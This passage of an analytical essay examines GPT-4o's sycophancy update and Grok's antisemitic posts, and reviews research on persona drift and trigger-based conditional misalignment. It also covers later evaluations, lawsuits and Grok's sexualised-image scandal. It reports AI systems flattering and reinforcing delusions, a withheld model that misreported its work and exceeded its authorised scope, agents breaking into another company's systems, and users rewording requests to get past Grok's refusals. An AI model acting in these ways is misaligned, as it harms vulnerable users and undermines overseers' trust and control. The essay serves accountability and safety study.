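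The April and July changes may have been more alike inside the models than the companies' explanations suggest, because training and instructions can both move a model along the same internal direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions in one model, OLMo-3, within the first 0.22% of its training on bulk text. They could still steer the model after post-training, which had changed how strongly the traits showed without erasing them.

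### Applying the character view to GPT-4o and Grok

On the character view, rewarding GPT-4o for answers that users liked would have made its Assistant more of a flatterer in general. Someone who praises every business plan may also applaud a decision to stop taking medication. This could explain why, as OpenAI reported, the model went beyond compliments to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". But a simpler possibility is that users gave a thumbs-up to each of these behaviours and training reinforced them separately.

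Grok looks more like a model that slipped out of its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open-weight models could move from their usual characters. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, collected 1,200 answers per role and averaged the activations for each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary Assistant. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to the Assistant included "supportive" and "diplomatic", and the most distant included "edgy", "irreverent" and "sarcastic". If GPT-4o and Grok are organised similarly, flattery could be an exaggeration of the Assistant, while an instruction to be "maximally based" would push a model away from it.

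Lu and colleagues also found that conversations could make a model drift from the Assistant without any such instruction. Coding and how-to questions kept it close, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and requests to reflect on its own workings made it drift. In one test, Llama drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Holding its activations within a normal range along the Assistant direction made its replies less harmful. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its usual character.

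The claim that a model has no values of its own and merely plays parts goes too far. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls the Assistant a "privileged persona" because post-training shifts the model strongly towards it. It adds that many roles a model can play may be too unstable to count as personas. MechaHitler may have been one of these roles. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as having consistent values, even if its behaviour varies between situations. The @grok bot's answers, which changed depending on who was asking, hardly fit that definition.

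Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains. The network may only simulate the Assistant and have no aims beyond that, or it may have its own aims and play the Assistant to serve them. Nothing in the public record of either incident helps decide between these possibilities, because flatterers and trolls are both familiar characters from the internet.

### The system view

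On the system view, a product's values are how the whole product behaves, including its instructions, search tools and filters. This fits the position of people who read Grok's posts, who had no reason to care whether the cause lay in θ or c. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about safety in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether a model is safe depends on where and how people use it. For example, a model asked to write an email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or for phishing, because the harmful part is on a web page that isn't in the model's input.

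Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to failures such as bias and toxicity. It applies only partly to Grok, since praise for Hitler is offensive however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

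The system view fits the definition of value drift as a change in what a model's behaviour treats as good or acceptable, and by that definition both products drifted. Oddly, the system view also implies that the @grok bot and the private Grok app had different values on 8 July even if they shared every weight. It also implies that adding a filter to block antisemitic drafts would improve Grok's values, although the model would still be writing the drafts.

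The view is therefore useful for deciding whether a product did harm, but it works poorly for predicting what the product will do next, because that requires considering how the same weights would respond to a different prompt. How firmly a model holds its values also depends on those responses.

### How much one line can change

One way to measure that firmness is to keep θ fixed, change c, and see how far E moves. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional misalignment* with models trained towards a Hitler persona. The training data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for that format.

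The researchers then asked "What is your name?" in the special format, under different system prompts, and counted how often the answer contained "Hitler". They also trained a second group of models on the same data with the extra line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the system prompt. The line was meant to give the model a reason for the strange answers, so that it would not learn to give them in general.

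| System prompt during the test | Trained without the extra line | Trained with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1% or less in most models |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | Nearly 100% |

With the weights fixed, one harmless-looking line more than doubled how often the persona appeared in the first group. Another line reduced that rate to zero but brought out the persona almost every time in the second group. Nobody could have predicted this from the wording, because the line's effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

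Dubiński and colleagues also tested near-verbatim versions of two of the three lines that xAI blamed, one about not being afraid to offend politically correct people and one about reflecting a post's tone. They gave these lines to the original GPT-4.1, to copies trained on secure code, and to copies trained on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The lines caused misaligned answers only in the copies trained on insecure code, where the rates were especially high. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew some misaligned answers from those copies.

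This result is the best available evidence that Grok's behavior in July depended on its weights as well as its instructions. It supports Zvi Mowshowitz's view that a politically incorrect prompt would not have made other leading chatbots praise Hitler. But it doesn't show that xAI had trained Grok on anything like insecure code. The test also left out the other nine old instructions and used standard questions, with no hostile thread for the model to copy, so GPT-4.1 might have done worse on X.

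### What this means for stability and repair

A model holds a value weakly if a single line in the prompt can suspend it, as seems to have happened with Grok's usual refusal to praise Hitler. A value is also weakly held if the model acts on it only when instructed to. OpenAI's patched prompt told GPT-4o to avoid "sycophantic flattery", but the model's restraint lasted only as long as that line stayed in the prompt and influenced the model more than the rest of the conversation did.

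A fault that comes from one line of a prompt is also easier to repair. xAI only had to correct the prompt (c), while OpenAI had to replace the model's weights (θ). However, deleting the instructions did not change Grok's weights, so another prompt or a hostile enough thread might have produced similar replies.

Retraining can also look like an easy way to repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, lowered the score to 0.5%. They caution that these results may not hold for bad behaviour other than emergent misalignment.

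Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide a fault instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as code. They call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the original training data. In another test, they trained the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers fell to near zero without the coding prompt and 0.41% with it.

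OpenAI avoided this risk by going back to GG, the late-March version, because its weights had never been through the April training. If it had tried to train the flattery out of HH, the April update, testers would have needed to try both ordinary questions and prompts that resembled the conversations in which users had rewarded flattery, such as emotional ones or those in which the user was proud of a plan.

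The companies could settle some of this with their own records. OpenAI could measure the sycophancy direction in GG and HH under both the old and the patched prompts. xAI could replay the July threads and check whether Grok moved away from its usual character or stayed close to it and copied the users' tone. Outsiders can't run either test because both require the models' activations.

### Whether Grok was only doing as it was told

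A simpler reply is that chatbots are meant to follow instructions. The developer told Grok to match the tone of posts and not to worry about causing offence, and it did. A model that ignored its system prompt whenever the prompt conflicted with its usual manner would be useless to businesses and harder for its developer to correct. On this argument, Grok followed instructions as it should, and the people who wrote them were at fault.

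This is partly right. The instructions were bad, and it would be unfair to expect a model to make up for every careless line in its prompt. But none of the eleven lines was an instruction to praise Hitler. The original GPT-4.1 received two of the worst lines and answered the test questions without becoming misaligned, so a model can follow them without producing hate speech, at least in an easier setting. xAI also said the bot should have answered responsibly or refused, so it did not regard obedience as a full defence.

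The reply also leaves unclear who gave the order. According to xAI, the old instructions came back by accident, which would mean nobody decided to use them on 7 July. The fault could therefore lie in the original wording, the failure to delete it, or the training that left Grok so easy to push into antisemitism. xAI was responsible for all three, so it would still be to blame even if it showed that the model's values hadn't changed.

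The argument hardly applies to GPT-4o. OpenAI's written rules prohibited sycophancy, but its training rewarded the model for pleasing users. If the model was following anything, it was the reward signal, which OpenAI had also chosen.

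## Whether the safeguards added afterwards caught later faults

OpenAI and xAI both promised to change how they check their products, and by December 2026 there was well over a year of later behaviour to compare with those promises. OpenAI's list was the more detailed. On 2 May 2025 OpenAI said it would:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block the launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the A/B test looked good and the evidence was hard to quantify
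- add sycophancy tests to its release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- sometimes run an extra "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch
- give hands-on testing by staff more weight in the final decision
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations

Two of these promises are hard to check. OpenAI planned the alpha phase only for "some cases", so it could launch a model without one and still keep its promise. Outsiders rarely learn what staff testers reported or how much weight OpenAI gave it. There is more public evidence on the other three.

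xAI promised less about testing. After the May 2025 incident it had undertaken to publish Grok's prompts, review edits to them and monitor answers around the clock. In July it added a filter for hate speech in the bot's posts and said it would publish the rewritten bot's prompt. Most of these measures control who edits the prompt or catch bad replies once Grok has written them.

### Sycophancy scores from GPT-5 onwards

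By the time it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had an offline test for sycophancy, using realistic messages that could draw a bad reply. It also measured how common sycophancy was in live conversations during early A/B tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, quotes the results from the system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a major model. The results compare the latest GPT-4o with its successor, gpt-5-main. Lower scores are better.

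| Measurement | Latest GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Score on fixed messages | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Sycophancy in live use, free users | – | 69% lower |
| Sycophancy in live use, paid users | – | 75% lower |

The A/B test in April counted only user reactions that flattery could improve. The live measurement fixes this weakness by looking for sycophancy in the replies themselves, so its results can count against a model that users like.

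The percentages don't show how much sycophancy was left. If 20 in every 100 GPT-4o replies were sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave about six, but if only two were, it would leave fewer than one. The comparison also reflects poorly on the rollback, because the latest GPT-4o, which people were using months after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, scored nearly three times as badly as its successor on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's figures don't include HH, so they can't show whether the new test would have stopped it.

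Outside evidence broadly supports the direction of the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* took 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience from an existing benchmark, and used another language model to play the user for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply. Weighted by severity, GPT-4o produced about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake official denial.

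GPT-5 also had lapses. In one conversation, it persuaded the simulated user to call a crisis line. The user then claimed to be in an ambulance, and later in hospital, while apparently still typing, and GPT-5 accepted both claims. The audit was small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

A falling score could also mean that the flattery is harder to see. *GPT-5s Are Alive* calls subtler sycophancy a large short-term improvement, but argues that training against one particular bad behaviour won't work in the long term, because it teaches developers to produce flattery that users don't notice. The audit can't rule this out, because it defines sycophancy mainly as overt praise. But it counted the reinforcement of delusions separately, and GPT-5 did less of that too.

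A single overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. In 2026, Anthropic measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance, and found it in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.052 because the companies used different conversations and scoring. But they suggest that flattery remains common on subjects where users are most invested in the answer and nobody can easily check it. A test that mixes such conversations with coding and homework questions would make the problem look much smaller.

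### Changes between major releases

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards. The addendum compares the new version with the one from 15 August on several sets of test conversations, including a new set on emotional reliance. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. The addendum is much more detailed than the thin release notes OpenAI published for the April GPT-4o update, which it had not announced in advance.

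A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. Researchers had run the same 14 openings on GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in mid-August 2025, and the audit repeated them in early October. In August, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour, such as disagreeing with a false claim or suggesting professional help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The October update may well explain the change, but the audit doesn't establish that. Such changes mean that any outside test of ChatGPT can be out of date within weeks.

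ChatGPT also has safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes software that moves sensitive conversations to safer models, along with reminders to take a break and wider access to crisis hotlines. These measures could explain why the audit also found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, and behaved badly about half as much. Most researchers test models through the API, so they may be measuring something quite different from what ChatGPT's users get.

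OpenAI's later tests have not shown steady progress. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz saw no improvement in the model's scores on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and objected that these tests only check whether a reply broke OpenAI's policies. Flattery usually doesn't break those policies, so the tests leave much the same gap that allowed HH to be released.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

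When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and a backlash followed at once. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, some users found GPT-4o more personable and engaging, and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Within a day Sam Altman was talking publicly about bringing GPT-4o back, and OpenAI did so. The auditors used GPT-4o through paid ChatGPT Plus accounts.

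OpenAI resumed selling GPT-4o even though its own test had just found the model far more sycophantic than its replacement. A better test would not have prevented this, because the existing one had detected the problem. OpenAI's promise to block launches covered new models, and GPT-4o was an old one that people were asking for.

There were reasonable arguments for bringing GPT-4o back. Many people had built routines around it, some had grown attached to it, and removing it without warning could itself distress them. Not everyone who preferred it wanted flattery. A model can be warm without endorsing everything its user believes, and GPT-5 may have been less pleasant to talk to. Moving sensitive conversations to a safer model also gave GPT-4o's users some protection they had not had in April.

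But OpenAI faced the same commercial pressure in August as in April. It had concluded in April that it was responsible for interpreting what users liked, and should not simply follow it. In August, it again chose which model to offer based on users' reactions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, over renewed objections from the model's admirers, nine months after the rollback and six months after publishing the comparison with GPT-5.

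### The lawsuits over harm to users

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over deaths and mental health crises that they blame on ChatGPT. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide. The plaintiffs in seven more suits filed that November claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*.

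Those claims are about GPT-4o in general. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in May 2025, say ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs but began giving him information on doses after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). If that is right, the trouble started about a year before HH. Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, three months after HH was withdrawn. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. If the families' accounts are accurate, the problem was probably not limited to the April update, and the rollback probably did not fully fix it.

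By the beginning of December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable in these cases. In February, a California court coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes the first eight, five of which involve deaths, including those of two teenagers. In April, a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the one over his mother's death, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The judge ruled on whether two courts could hear related claims, not on what ChatGPT had caused.

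The complaints in the coordinated cases refer to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". As National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains, the word "design" matters because product liability law covers products, not services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", but in a case against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. If the California court does the same, the families could argue that a tendency to please users is a defect.

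The plaintiffs would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm. OpenAI denies this in the Raine case and blames the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In the Nelson case, its spokesperson said that the version he had used was no longer available and that ChatGPT's safeguards had since improved. That doesn't answer the claim that the old version was unsafe.

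Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) summarises their claim that ChatGPT is designed to be agreeable so that users trust it, and that this leads it to reinforce delusions and encourage dangerous behaviour. They want courts to order changes to how it works. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

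Three more private suits reached the San Francisco court that month, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), his family's lawyers say ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A search for forbidden content would probably not flag either word. If the family's account is accurate, the danger came from how the conversations developed over time, which a test of single replies would miss.

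### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's promise to block launches had its clearest public test in September 2026. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal report, describes them:

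- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done.
- It exceeded its "scope authorization", meaning that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

In May 2025 OpenAI was still using its deception tests mainly to track progress. Sixteen months later, it stopped a model because of poor results on such tests, even though the model was more capable than its predecessor in other respects and the timing was expensive for the company. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept the promise at least once.

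The decision was in some ways easier than the one about HH, because tests had measured what was wrong with Astra. In April 2025, the case against HH rested on staff who felt that something was off. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether such a vague warning would stop a launch today if every score looked good. The company also had strong outside reasons for caution. Earlier that summer, hundreds of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a cybersecurity test.

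Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up whenever it meets an obstacle. OpenAI calls this laziness, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on it. Training against laziness could plausibly have made the model more willing to overstep, much as rewarding answers that users liked made GPT-4o more willing to flatter. OpenAI has not said that this happened. The comparison suggests why a release process needs to test for the fault opposite to the one the developer is trying to fix.

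Checks before a public launch also don't cover models the company uses only internally. Mint notes that many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved models it never meant to release. OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. *Path to Astra* says the company also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. Nothing like this existed for HH, but HH could only talk, whereas an agent that can reach the internet can do damage before it is released to users.

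### Grok's replies in November 2025

Grok failed publicly again in November 2025, a little over four months after the July episode. Users found that the @grok bot praised Musk absurdly, for example by ranking him above professional athletes for fitness. Musk said that people had manipulated it with adversarial prompts, much as he had first said in July. The bot also wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, and the French authorities began looking into the posts.

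Ordinary tests before release could have caught both faults. To find the first, a tester could ask Grok to compare Musk with various people, then ask the same questions about another executive and see whether the answers were equally favorable. xAI had particular reason to try this, because Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions in July. To find the second, a tester could ask about the Holocaust in French as well as English. Testing only in English would have been a poor choice, because Grok's July tirades had appeared in several languages.

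The reply in French also got past whatever filter xAI had added to screen the bot's posts. Holocaust denial phrased as a technical remark about ventilation or disinfectant contains no slurs and praises nobody, so a filter for hateful language could easily miss it. Someone who knows the history would recognise it at once, which is a reason to have people read a sample of replies in each language.

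Grok's tendency to agree with its users has also been slow to disappear. In July 2026, Timoneda's audit found that Grok 4.3 still adjusted its answers on abortion to suit conservatives.

### The sexualised images

A much larger scandal began a few weeks later. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" that could generate photorealistic nudity, and that it later let users edit photographs. That December it opened the image tools to everyone. People began uploading pictures of real women, and sometimes children, and asking Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, and that more than 20,000 of them appeared to show children.

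Staff could have found this fault almost immediately by uploading a photograph of a clothed, consenting colleague and asking Grok to change the clothes for a bikini. A class action filed that January alleges that xAI did not do appropriate red-teaming. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaint also quotes an instruction in Grok's published prompt that, outside certain listed policies, the model had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". This allegation fits badly with the idea that the fault was an oversight.

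A test finds a fault only when a product does something its developer doesn't want. If xAI wanted Grok to make sexual images with few limits, testers would not have counted those images as a fault. Virginia takes roughly this view in the suit it filed on 23 November 2026, when it and Oregon became the first states to sue over the images. Its complaint says that for the companies, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. The defendants include SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company says it acted promptly to tighten its protections once it learned of the misuse.

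The images of children differ because xAI's own rules forbade them, and Grok's safeguards against them failed. In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man facing criminal charges over such images, and its complaint describes how the safeguards failed. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that Grok refused his requests on "numerous occasions", but that he kept rewording them until some worked. xAI had met the same weakness in February 2025, when slight rewordings got round its patch for one viral question. A test that repeats each forbidden request in dozens of forms would probably have exposed this weakness.

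xAI's repairs were also incomplete. On 8 January 2026 it limited the image tools on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse them but did not stop a subscriber from doing so. In the middle of the month it announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX* notes that in early February, Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from Grok after telling it that the people shown had not consented. Virginia's investigators say Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes even advised users on how to evade them. According to the company's own complaint, Harwood went on using it until 18 February.

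The company's monitoring now produces results. PetaPixel reports company figures showing 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in 2026, up to mid-July. But those reports are about users, and most concern images or requests that already exist, so they don't show that the company tests new features more thoroughly before releasing them.

More than a dozen people have sued over images of themselves, and the courts have not yet decided who is responsible. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused on 28 September 2026 to pause the class action or move it to Texas. The published prompt may matter more in that case than it did as a safeguard. Anyone could read the line about adult content, but xAI had promised only to let the public comment on its prompts and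 was not obliged to change one that people objected to.
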